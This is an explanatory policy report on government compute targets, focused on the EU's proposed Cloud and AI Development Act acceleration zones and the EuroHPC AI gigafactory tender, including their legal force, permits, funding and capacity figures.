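# Compute targets and special compute zones: sovereignty, oversight or industrial policy

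## What compute is and how governments act on it

Compute is the processing power needed to develop and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. A growing number of governments set compute targets, which are goals for how much compute their territory should hold, measured in megawatts, chips or share of the world total. Several also designate special compute zones, where data centre developers can get permits and power connections faster than elsewhere, sometimes in return for security commitments. The European Commission included both ideas in the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a draft EU regulation it proposed on 3 June 2026. The UK has AI Growth Zones, and China and the Gulf states have their own programmes.

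Governments give three reasons for acting on compute. They want to keep using AI whatever other states decide (sovereignty), they want investment and growth (industrial policy), and some want to know and influence what the most advanced developers are doing (oversight). A data centre can serve one of these purposes without serving the other two. Which one it serves depends on what is inside it, who owns it and where its parts came from.

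### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor does them more or less in sequence. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* also counts custom chips for narrower jobs, such as Google's TPUs.

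A cluster is a set of chips that works as a single system. *GPU Clusters Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses the term "AI supercomputer" when high-bandwidth links join the chips. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses the chips, with its power supply and cooling. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not they share a network. One data centre can therefore hold several clusters and serve many customers, so a country's total capacity doesn't show how large a model it could train.

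### Training and inference

Training builds a model from data. Inference is the running of the finished model for users.

A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once, all exchanging data, so it needs a lot of power in one place. *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) cites a projection that a single run may need 1 gigawatt (GW) at one site by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. Sites of 1 GW already exist. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest operating site is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs it for the AI developer Anthropic. It has about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. The largest site on that list will reach about 2.3 GW in 2028, still far short of 8 GW.

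*Choosing an AI training venue* (Uptime Institute, 2026) points out that training is not interactive, so delay on outside networks is irrelevant and a remote location will do. Inference is different when a person is waiting for the response. TeleGeography, a telecoms research firm, says that work sensitive to delay must be done close to users. But a model that spends an hour on a programming task can run in northern Sweden without anyone noticing the extra delay.

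Training a model takes far more compute than producing one answer, which is called inference, but models produce billions of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference already took most AI compute. The consultancy McKinsey forecasts in *The future of AI workloads* that inference will overtake training only by 2030. The two probably count different things, since the earlier paper includes search, translation and voice recognition, which were large businesses before chatbots. On either count, a country that mainly wants its firms and hospitals to use AI needs permanent inference capacity, while one that wants to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, needs a few very large sites. Operators can switch training hardware to inference, but the Uptime Institute notes that it can't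 be used for anything else.

### The units, and one cluster converted

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as distance is measured in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour.

Chips vary a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses one H100-equivalent to mean the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Nvidia's data sheet lists that peak as 3,958 trillion operations per second for numbers stored in 8 bits, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros, which most users cannot take advantage of. Epoch AI therefore halves the figure to 1,979 trillion (1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s).

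IT load is the electrical power, in megawatts, available to the computing equipment. The whole facility draws more, mostly for cooling. When it lacks better data, Epoch AI estimates the facility's total power by multiplying IT load by 1.2 for hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and by 1.4 for everyone else.

Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, makes a convenient example. By Epoch AI's count it reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the network add to that. Epoch AI's multiplier for these extras, which it derives from a newer Nvidia server, is 1.74. Hence:

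- Speed: 200,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s
- IT load: 200,000 × 700 W × 1.74 ≈ 244 MW
- Whole facility: 244 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 290 to 340 MW

Published figures for the site are 280 MW from Epoch AI and 300 MW from Shamir and Negele, so the calculation is about right, if a little high. Such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations, a quantity that appears in some AI rules, in about three days at full speed or nine days at a third of full speed.

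The same arithmetic can be used to compare Colossus with two other machines. Stargate Abilene is a site in Texas that the cloud company Oracle runs for OpenAI, and JUPITER is a public European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Peak FLOP/s (8-bit, no sparsity) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (February 2025) | 200,000 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 244 MW IT load, as calculated |
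| Stargate Abilene (November 2026) | about 1 million, projected | 2 × 10²¹ | 824 MW IT load |
| JUPITER (2025) | about 20,000 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 15.8 MW, measured on a benchmark |

Abilene has roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, against about 820 at Colossus, because its chips are newer. Computing speed per megawatt therefore rises over time as sites install newer chips.

FLOP/s figures also depend on how they are measured. EuroHPC JU (2025), the EU body that bought JUPITER, advertises up to 80 exaFLOP/s (80 × 10¹⁸) using 8-bit numbers and sparsity. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, the machine's entry in the world ranking of supercomputers, gives 1 exaFLOP/s. Both figures are correct, but the ranking uses a scientific benchmark with much longer, more precise numbers. The number format alone accounts for most of the eightyfold difference.

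The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Most such figures are outside estimates based on satellite pictures of cooling units and building permits. Epoch AI expects its IT load estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Such figures also measure capacity rather than use. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European technology policy think tank interface, puts typical utilisation in clusters with many clients at 30–40%.

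### Who makes it

A data centre comes near the end of a long supply chain. The table shows the chain as the OECD and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describe it.

| Step | Leading firms | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and reusable circuit designs | Cadence, Synopsys (US), Arm (UK) | over 60% of the software market, 70% of circuit designs |
| Chip design | Nvidia (US), then AMD, Google and Amazon (US), Huawei (China) | Nvidia over 80% of GPUs for AI |
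| Lithography, which prints the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | sole maker of the most advanced machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US) | TSMC about 90% of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | SK Hynix over 50% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chip and memory | TSMC (Taiwan) | nearly all of the main process, CoWoS |
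| Cloud service | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | over 60% of the world market |

China takes part in most steps of the chip supply chain, but its share varies widely. Evertiq (2025), an electronics trade publication, puts that share at 24% of wafer fabrication and 30% of assembly and testing, but only 6% of chip design and 3% of design software and circuit designs. These figures cover all semiconductors, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines, so they are a poor guide to China's position in AI chips.

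The EU holds one step of the chip supply chain outright, lithography. This gives it bargaining power but no chips, because ASML's machines go to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A European chip factory would not necessarily have relieved the recent shortage either, because the bottlenecks were packaging and memory. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. An industry briefing cited by Evertiq counts more than 50 countries in the chain and calls full national self-supply virtually unfeasible without massive investment and many years of coordination. Most governments can therefore act soon only on the last steps, the data centre and the cloud service.

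### What governments can do about it

Sastry and colleagues identified four kinds of compute policy in use in early 2024: investment in domestic capacity, subsidised access, export controls and reporting requirements. Governments also use compute targets, special compute zones and procurement rules, and each tool applies to a different group.

A capacity target binds nobody outside government. If it has any effect, that is because ministries must explain a shortfall and investors take the target as a promise that permits and power will follow. Rules on siting and permits apply directly to data centre developers, and to the local authorities and grid operators who would otherwise delay them. These rules cost the treasury little and give the state something to bargain with, which is why Shamir and Negele would ask developers and compute providers in special compute zones for security commitments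 in exchange for speed and partly subsidised power.

The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. A construction grant encourages investors to build, while a credit for cloud time encourages researchers and start-ups to use more computing and ends up as revenue for the cloud company. Sastry and colleagues note that credits are quick to introduce, since they need no new institution, but can strengthen the largest providers, which is a greater concern for countries other than the US and China. With an advance purchase, the state promises to buy computing time before the site exists, and lenders will then finance it. Private firms do this too. According to the OECD, Nvidia is obliged through 2032 to buy any capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave cannot sell. A buyer whose long-term commitment makes a facility viable is called an anchor customer.

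Under public ownership, a public body buys the machine and decides who may use it. So far, this has mainly benefited academics, whom rising costs had shut out of large-scale AI research. Procurement rules apply to public bodies when they buy cloud services, and therefore indirectly to any provider that wants to sell to them. One aim of CADA, stated before the Commission drafted the text, was to enable a narrow set of highly critical uses to run on secure cloud capacity based in the EU.

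Export controls restrict the makers of chips and chipmaking equipment directly, and buyers abroad indirectly. The United States has applied them to AI chips since October 2022. Reporting duties apply to model developers and cluster owners. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required notice of any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second. On the figures above, Colossus 1 would be at four times that threshold and JUPITER would be below it.

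### Three purposes, and what success would look like

Sovereignty here means the ability to keep using and controlling a technology without another state's consent. Few people who write about it mean total independence. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) calls for operational control "without excessive reliance on external actors". These descriptions leave open whether a country must control the location of the machines, their ownership or the supply of chips. Shamir and Negele distinguish "sovereign" compute, which the EU or its member states own, from "domestic" compute, which is in Europe but privately owned. JUPITER meets the tests of location and ownership but not chip supply, since it runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors. An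 American company's data centre in Finland would meet only the location test. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that judging by where data is stored can overstate a country's actual control, but adds that many countries have no meaningful AI compute to control.

A fair test of success would be whether, and for how long, hospitals, ministries and armed forces could keep running the models they depend on if a foreign government or supplier withdrew. Machines already in place might last for years, but replacements are harder to get, with new chip generations arriving every year or two.

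Oversight is a public authority's ability to know what frontier AI developers are building or running, to test it and to require changes. Sastry and colleagues divide compute's contribution into visibility, allocation (influence over which systems get built, when and by whom) and enforcement. Oversight would succeed if the authority could list the frontier models in training or in use on its territory, have its own testers examine them and make a developer change or stop something. Adding computing capacity doesn't by itself give an authority any of these abilities. A country could triple its capacity and learn nothing about what runs there, and it might know a good deal with only a few sites if it had firm reporting duties.

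Industrial policy uses public money and powers to build up industries that the market would not build, or would build more slowly. For compute, it succeeds if it attracts investment that would not have come anyway and domestic firms use the computing time profitably, with gains larger than the public cost. Announced investment is a bad measure of this success. Epoch AI attributes $26 billion of the roughly $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of IT load to servers and network equipment, which most countries import. Shamir and Negele point to the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, where data centres have been built but much of the value chain, and many of those who profit from it, stayed abroad.

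## The EU's data centre target and acceleration zones

The EU aims to triple its data centre capacity, and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has drafted the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) for this purpose. The Commission set the goal in its AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025. It then ran a public consultation, which drew 436 responses according to CADA's explanatory memorandum, and held more than 100 meetings with companies, researchers, think tanks and campaigners. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a positive opinion on 8 May 2026 but asked for further improvements. The Commission published its proposal on 3 June.

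The impact assessment identified two problems: the EU has too little computing capacity, and it depends on foreign companies for the cloud and AI services that run on that capacity. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes these problems as consecutive stages of one value chain. CADA addresses them with different measures. Acceleration zones and strategic projects are meant to add capacity, while a scale of four "assurance levels" for cloud services bought by public bodies is meant to reduce dependence. These measures are largely separate, and a data centre in an acceleration zone doesn't have to reach any assurance level.

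CADA has two legal bases in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 173(3) lets the EU support the competitiveness of its industry but not harmonise national laws, so the Commission uses it for research and innovation programmes. Article 114 allows harmonisation where differences between national rules obstruct the single market. The Commission relies on it for the data centre rules, arguing that member states' differing approaches to expansion, sustainability and permits could fragment that market. CADA is industrial policy and sovereignty policy, and neither legal basis concerns the oversight of AI.

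### One goal, two deadlines

In the memorandum, the Commission gives the EU "the next five-to-seven years" to triple its capacity. By 2035, the EU should have what the memorandum calls "the needed capacity". In a written reply to Parliament on 23 March, ten weeks before the proposal, the Commissioner in charge gave a more definite date of 2030 for the tripling, with capacity matching the EU's needs by 2035 (Virkkunen, 2026, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*).

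The two dates are consistent if the years are counted from the Action Plan, because five years from April 2025 ends in April 2030. The more natural reading of "next" counts from the proposal, which puts the deadline between mid-2031 and mid-2033. The choice affects how fast companies would have to build. Tripling in seven years takes growth of about 17% a year, tripling in five takes about 25%, and tripling between the date of Virkkunen's reply and the end of 2030 takes about 26%. An official asked in 2031 whether the EU had missed its target could honestly answer either way.

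The memorandum also gives no starting figure or unit, so it isn't clear whether megawatts, floor space or computing speed should triple. The 2035 goal is vaguer still, because "needed capacity" will depend on how the Commission estimates demand at the time.

### What legal force the goal has

An explanatory memorandum sets out the Commission's case for its own proposal. Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, don't adopt it, and it never becomes part of the law. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law, are part of the law and help courts interpret it, but only the articles create duties.

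The tripling goal is in the memorandum. The recitals on data centres don't repeat it, and Articles 7 to 15, which cover national strategies, computing support, zones, strategic projects and monitoring, contain no capacity figure. The remaining articles are unlikely to contain one, because they deal with cloud assurance levels, public procurement, the sharing of public-sector computing, open source software and final provisions such as the review clause, according to the Commission's summary. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) is a staff working document, so no figure in it could bind a government either.

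The absence of a capacity figure in CADA isn't just a matter of drafting style, because the Commission uses numbers elsewhere in the text. In the recitals, it cites existing EU targets for 75% of businesses to use cloud services, big data and AI, and for 10,000 "edge nodes" (small computing sites close to users). It also encourages governments to award small and medium-sized firms at least 25% of certain innovation contracts.

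Article 7 comes closest to making governments plan for more capacity. Within a year of CADA entering into force, each member state would need a national cloud and AI strategy, unless it already had an adequate one. The strategy would have to include measures to support data centres, especially "high-value" ones, and to invest in large computing sites such as AI gigafactories. Governments would reassess their strategies against performance indicators at least every three years. But Article 7 doesn't assign each country a share of the EU goal, so a government could set itself a modest target.

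Article 15 tasks the Commission with monitoring the compute available in the EU, the demand for data centre capacity, and the gap between them, including areas with too little capacity. Governments could then use these areas as acceleration zones. Article 15 does not set a method, a common unit or a date for the first estimate. Under the recitals, the Commission may make non-binding recommendations on how to close the gap.

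The stated purpose of Article 15 is to track progress towards the objectives of the Digital Decade Policy Programme, the EU's existing set of digital targets for 2030. But the European Commission notes in the memorandum that this programme has no target for compute or data centre capacity, so the monitoring would have nothing to measure progress against, at least at first. A recital calls on the Commission to review the Digital Decade targets, and this review is probably the easiest way for a capacity figure to enter EU law later.

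The duties therefore concern procedure. The Commission could take a member state to court for failing to designate a required zone, but not for designating one and seeing its capacity stay flat. This is a weakness if the goal is meant as a promise, but it makes sense because private companies build most data centres. A binding national quota would make governments legally responsible for investment decisions they don't take. The Commission's general review of CADA wouldn't add much pressure, because it is due only five years after the law enters into force. Even if that happened in 2027, the review would come in 2032, two years after Virkkunen's date.

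### How an acceleration zone would work

Articles 10 to 13 would affect data centre developers more than any other part of CADA. They set out the steps from a government choosing a site to a company getting its permit.

**Designation.** A member state must designate at least one zone within six months of CADA's entry into force if data centre capacity "is being deployed" on its territory. CADA doesn't define that phrase, but a single project seems enough to trigger the duty. CADA also sets no minimum size for a zone, so one industrial estate might satisfy the duty. The deadline for designating zones falls six months before the deadline for the national strategies, which should explain what the zones are for.

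**Choice of site.** Governments must consider eight aspects when they designate a zone:

- its location, its dimensions, and the minimum and maximum size of the facilities it could hold
- present and future grid capacity, with the scope for storage and clean generation on site
- present and future network connections
- whether the zone can help phase out old copper telephone networks
- nearby facilities that could reuse the waste heat
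- the measures taken to speed up permits there
- a preference for brownfield land, meaning land that someone has already built on
- how sustainably the site could function, including its carbon emissions and resilience to climate change

A government only has to consider these factors, so it could still choose a greenfield site with no use for the waste heat. It must involve the relevant national, regional and local authorities, along with telecoms and grid operators, but the list does not include residents.

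Where appropriate, governments must analyse how much energy each zone will need and what emissions would follow, and repeat the analysis at least every three years. Grid operators would then take "due account" of the results in their development plans, so that they can invest before the demand arrives. The Commission calls sufficient and timely energy supply "a fundamental enabling condition" for the zones. But CADA only feeds information into grid planning, and doesn't give a data centre in a zone the right to a grid connection by a certain date.

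The main innovation is the **aggregated baseline permit**. Normally each developer applies for its own permits and commissions its own environmental studies. In an acceleration zone, the authorities would carry out the assessments, such as groundwater studies, once for the whole area and then issue one permit that authorises data centres there in general. Developers would need further permits only for activities that the baseline permit doesn't cover.

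It is still unclear what the baseline permit covers. Article 13 excludes "installation-specific permits", while the corresponding recital excludes grid connection permits. If both exceptions apply, a developer in a zone could have most of the paperwork done and still have to wait for electricity.

The permit procedure for each project in a zone may take at most 12 months from the day the developer submits a comprehensive application, and member states may set shorter limits. Where national law gives important projects a status of highest national significance, data centres in the zone would get that status. Article 13 itself contains no penalty for a late decision and no automatic approval.

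Every data centre project in an acceleration zone would automatically count as a "strategic project" under another proposed EU law, on speeding up environmental assessments, and could use the faster procedures in that law's annex. How much time this saves depends on what Parliament and the Council do with that proposal.

A developer could ask one office, the single information point, for help with all the authorisations it needs throughout the life of the project. The office could coordinate applications for building, water, heat and grid connections, but CADA gives it no power to grant the permits itself. It must pay particular attention to smaller firms, and its tasks may also include informing the public, "with the aim of increasing public acceptance".

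If CADA entered into force on, say, 1 July 2027, governments would have to designate their zones by 1 January 2028. A company that submitted a complete application that day should have its permit by 1 January 2029, leaving two years to build the data centre and connect it before the end of 2030. This is a favourable case, because CADA sets no deadline for the baseline permit, and the authorities must finish all the area-wide assessments before they can issue it. The slow part of the process could move from the developer's application to the government's preparation.

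Companies that build outside the zones would also miss out on the easier rules. Connect Europe (2026), a lobby group for telecoms companies, supports the zones but warns of "a two-speed deployment framework" and of a few large companies crowding out smaller ones. It wants the easier rules to apply everywhere. Telecoms companies have an interest in this, since their computing sites tend to be smaller and more spread out, but the point about scale is fair, because a company with a large legal team and a gigawatt project is well placed to use a new procedure quickly.

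### What operators in a zone would have to do

CADA places few duties on operators. Article 11, on conditions within the zones, has two paragraphs, and both are instructions to governments.

Under the first, a member state that sets sustainability requirements for data centres in a zone must use indicators from an existing EU reporting scheme, such as energy use, water use and the reuse of waste heat. The rule makes requirements comparable across borders, but it doesn't fix a level for any of them. One country could set a strict limit on drinking water use and another a loose one, as long as both measured it the same way. Tougher common rules may not come from elsewhere either. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported in late November on a leaked draft that would keep new commitments voluntary.

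The second paragraph covers the zone's resources, which would include land and power. Governments must make sure that companies get them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms", and must prevent speculative reservation and foreclosure. An example of speculative reservation is a company booking grid capacity for a data centre it may never build, perhaps to sell the site on or to keep a rival out. The rule is useful because a zone creates the kind of scarce asset that people hoard.

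Articles 10 to 13 set no conditions on who owns a data centre, whose chips it uses or which customers it serves. An American hyperscaler could build in a zone on the same terms as a European cloud company. The rule against discrimination might make it hard for a government to favour the European company, although a court would have to settle that.

### Strategic projects

CADA uses the term "strategic project" in a second sense, which has nothing to do with environmental assessment. Under Article 14, the Commission could designate individual "data centre strategic projects" after open calls for expressions of interest. A project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

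- It runs infrastructure that directly supports essential public functions, such as research, healthcare or public safety.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It contributes to the security and stability of the electricity grid, for instance by including large clean generation and storage facilities.
- It supports the use of chips, servers or quantum computers that companies designed or manufactured in the EU.
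- It addresses a major shortage of compute in an area that the Commission has identified under Article 15, and contributes significantly to the local economy.

Article 14 doesn't require the project to be in an acceleration zone. The designation would last for the project's predicted lifetime, and the Commission could withdraw it if the project stopped meeting the criteria or the application contained incorrect information that affected the result.

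Since a project needs to meet only two criteria, very different projects could qualify. A university data centre with European processors would qualify under the first and fourth criteria, and a foreign company's site with efficient cooling and a large battery would qualify under the second and third. Only the fourth criterion concerns the supply of chips, and it doesn't specify how many must be European. The criteria cover several worthwhile aims, but none is mandatory, which gives the Commission a lot of discretion.

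A project that lost the designation would lose "all rights connected to that status", but Article 14 doesn't list any. The benefits are in the recitals. Member states may support strategic projects financially, within the EU's rules on state aid, and the projects should receive support from EU funds. Those that meet the conditions of the proposed European Competitiveness Fund should also get its "competitiveness seal", a quality label. Public support should go to projects that the market would not finance, without crowding out private money. The value of the status will therefore depend largely on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

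### What CADA contains on AI safety

The European Commission mainly leaves safety to the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which sets rules for AI systems and general-purpose models on the EU market. In the memorandum, the Commission says the Act protects people's health, safety and basic rights to a high standard but "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". CADA is meant to fill that gap.

A few passages touch on safety. One recital links the EU's ability to develop and govern frontier AI to its values and safety standards. Another calls for better ways of testing AI agents (systems that act with some autonomy) to "minimise unintended autonomous behaviour", and Article 4 makes this a research objective. A third suggests exploring "secure and verifiable compute" so that manufacturers can use AI in sensitive settings. All of these belong to the research and innovation programme. None is a condition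 for building in a zone or becoming a strategic project. The criteria for "frontier AI priority projects", which would get publicly funded computing time, don't include safety either.

There is a reasonable case for this division, because the AI Act's duties cover a model sold in Europe even if a company trained it in Texas, while a condition attached to a zone would reach only the data centres inside it. But the authorities running a zone might learn a good deal about a site's electricity and water use and still have no right under CADA to know what models its customers were training. CADA would let developers build faster without making the security commitments that Shamir and Negele wanted in exchange.

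### The negotiations in December 2026

CADA follows the ordinary legislative procedure. Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council", according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, so both must approve the same text. In early December 2026, both were still working on their own versions.

Two rapporteurs, the members of Parliament responsible for preparing its position, have written a draft report with amendments. *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026), an opinion piece that welcomes the draft, describes several changes that would affect data centres. The rapporteurs want "participation before designation", meaning people would have a say before a government designates a zone. They also want benefits shared with host communities, more transparency about environmental effects, and effective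 access to land and infrastructure for European companies.

The Commission's text would have governments follow an "AI first" principle in their national strategies, under which organisations consider what AI could do for them when they review how they work. One of the rapporteurs' changes would have governments weigh this principle against verified grid capacity, expected power demand, local water supplies and national energy and climate plans. This could matter because a government would have to check that the electricity exists before planning to use it. None of the changes Cattan describes would move the tripling goal into the articles. The rest of Parliament could still reject or amend the rapporteurs' draft.

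Ireland holds the rotating presidency of the Council until the end of the year, so it is drafting the governments' common position. According to Cattan, it has produced two sets of amendments that were not yet public. Wade (2026) argues in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* that the Irish revisions would make it easier for large American companies to qualify as "sovereign". Wade is a critic of data centre expansion, and the claim concerns the cloud assurance levels more than the zones. If it is right, the Council is moving towards looser sovereignty rules while Parliament's rapporteurs are moving towards stricter ones, and that disagreement could delay the less controversial parts of the law.

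Outside the two institutions, the European Parliamentary Research Service reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about access to the European cloud market and consider the proposal discriminatory. In a piece promoted by AI Policy Bulletin (2026), Salvatore d'Ambrosio calls on Parliament and the Council to give towns a voice, a share of the benefits and enforceable commitments, which is close to what the rapporteurs propose. Two advisory bodies, the European Economic and Social Committee (*Cloud and AI Development Act*) and the European Committee of the Regions (*Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act*), are preparing opinions, which lawmakers are free to ignore.

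Lithuania takes over the Council presidency in January 2027. Once Parliament and the Council have settled their positions, they must negotiate a common text. Governments will have six months from the date that text enters into force to designate their first zones.

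## How the EU's AI factories and gigafactories are funded and governed

CADA's acceleration zones are for companies that build data centres with their own money. The EU also pays for compute directly through EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys supercomputers for the EU and participating states. EuroHPC's AI factories are publicly backed centres built around these machines. Its planned AI gigafactories would be at least three times the size of the largest AI factory. Private consortia would build and run the gigafactories, and public bodies would buy part of the computing time.

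### The AI factories

An AI factory combines a supercomputer with staff who help start-ups and smaller firms to use it, free of charge. There are 19 AI factories, according to EuroHPC JU's press release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (30 July 2026). There are also 13 "antennas", smaller centres that connect users elsewhere to a factory's machine.

EuroHPC JU estimates that JUPITER, the largest machine, has a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's figure is 20,000. The July press release also prematurely lists Alice Recoque, a French machine of the same class, among 12 supercomputers already deployed. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), from November, gives its arrival date as 2027. All of EuroHPC's working machines are in the TOP500 ranking and JUPITER is in the top ten,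 but the ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity.

### The legal basis for something larger

EuroHPC originally had no mandate to support private sites on this scale. The Council of the EU gave it one on 16 January 2026 with Regulation 2026/150, which amended the EuroHPC Regulation of 2021. Under the amended text, a gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factory.

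Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the amendment let the EU and participating states either pay part of the cost of the computing equipment or promise to buy an equivalent amount of computing time. EuroHPC JU chose to buy time. The public therefore pays nothing until a site works, but it owns none of the equipment when the contract ends.

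### Seven sites in two sizes

EuroHPC JU opened the tender on 30 July 2026. It had raised the number of sites to seven after strong interest in an earlier round, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Lot 1 is for four medium-scale sites and Lot 2 for three large ones. Each site would open at a reduced size (phase 1) and expand later (phase 2). The minimum sizes and maximum EU contributions in the table come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

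| | Each medium site (Lot 1) | Each large site (Lot 2) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| H100-equivalents, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| IT load, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| EU purchases, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU purchases, phase 2 | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

At their minimum size in phase 1, the seven gigafactories together would have about as much compute as xAI's Colossus 1 had in February 2025. In phase 2 they would have 60% of the million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for one site, Stargate Abilene, in November 2026. Their combined IT load of 930 MW would be below that of Amazon's New Carlisle site. The gap will probably widen before the gigafactories open, because private companies are still building.

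Consortia may build gigafactories larger than the minimum sizes. At Abilene's density of about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 930 MW would be enough for 1.1 million. There is no upper limit on size, although EU funding doesn't rise above the amounts in the table.

Even a site of the minimum size could train a large model. With 100,000 H100-equivalents running at a third of full speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 18 days. But one customer would need the whole site for that time, and public users will have only a share of its capacity.

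In the tender, EuroHPC JU calculates H100-equivalents slightly differently from Epoch AI, using a weighted average over seven number formats and adjusting for memory speed. By this measure, one chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system counts as 7.26 H100s. A medium site could therefore open with fewer than 3,500 of these chips and reach full size with about 10,300.

A consortium may spread a gigafactory over several sites, even in different countries, but at least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2. EuroHPC JU requires comparatively little experience. A consortium's members must together have built and operated a data centre of at least 5 MW in the past three years, which is one twenty-fourth of the IT load of a full medium site.

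### Who pays, and when

EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion of investment. The consortium must raise this money itself, including what it needs for the building, electricity and staff. It has up to 18 months after signing the contract to get the site running and pass a technical audit. The EU and participating states start paying for computing time only after the site passes the audit, and they pay in instalments over five years.

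The EU may contribute up to 17% of IT capital cost, which covers chips, storage, networks, racks, dedicated cooling and essential software. Participating states must contribute at least as much. Together, the EU and these states would normally pay for computing time worth up to 34% of that cost.

The 17% cap could reduce what a large site receives. To qualify for the full €1 billion over both phases, a site would need about €5.9 billion of IT equipment, which is more than EuroHPC JU's estimate for a whole gigafactory. If a site cost €5 billion and all of that went on IT equipment, the EU could pay at most €850 million.

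Some potential bidders think the guarantee is too small. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, told a press conference in November 2026 that he was disappointed by the tender. Höttges said operators had expected public customers to use 30 to 35% of a site, but that percentage applied only to the computing part. This left at most 10 to 15% of the whole site, and he said his investors couldn't finance a site on those terms. The 30 to 35% is probably the sum of the two 17% shares.

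Höttges was arguing for better terms for his own company, but Deutsche Telekom's existing data centre in Munich suggests his figure is realistic. It will have 20 MW after an expansion, which is within the 15–30 MW range that EuroHPC JU gives as a guide for a medium site in phase 1. The original build and the expansion together cost about €1.25 billion. Public purchases of €200 million would cover 16% of that total, which excludes electricity.

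Höttges also complained that operators must reserve 60% of capacity for the public sector, and that this would leave many chips idle. That is harder to match with the tender, because the 60% in the purchasing rules is one type of service's share of the computing time that public bodies buy from a large site. He may have had another clause in mind or misread this one.

The Munich site is also some evidence of demand. It opened in February 2026 and had sold out by November, with customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck. But a company that can sell 20 MW of capacity may still struggle to sell 120 MW, and a Telekom board member said at the same event that finding customers is harder than finding money, land or power.

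Most of the EU money isn't yet available. The contract commits the EU only to the €1 billion for phase 1, as Stan (2026) pointed out on launch day in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*. The other €4 billion depends on a successor to EuroHPC and on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which Parliament and the Council must still agree on. Once the money is available, a consortium has 12 months to expand. If the money never comes, a medium gigafactory at its minimum size would have about as much compute as JUPITER and would not meet the legal definition of a gigafactory.

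National budgets matter just as much. A bid is eligible only if the host country has formally committed money to the programme. If higher-ranked bids from the same country use up that money, EuroHPC JU can't select the country's next bid, however well it scored, and could select a weaker bid from another country instead.

### What the public money would buy

EuroHPC JU doesn't want to buy raw chip time alone, which would be of little use to a ministry without AI engineers. It divides the services of a gigafactory into three layers:

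- Layer 1 is managed access to the hardware, with software that distributes jobs among the chips. It suits research institutes and companies with their own AI teams.
- Layer 2 adds ready-made tools for building, training and adapting models, so that developers don't have to manage the machines.
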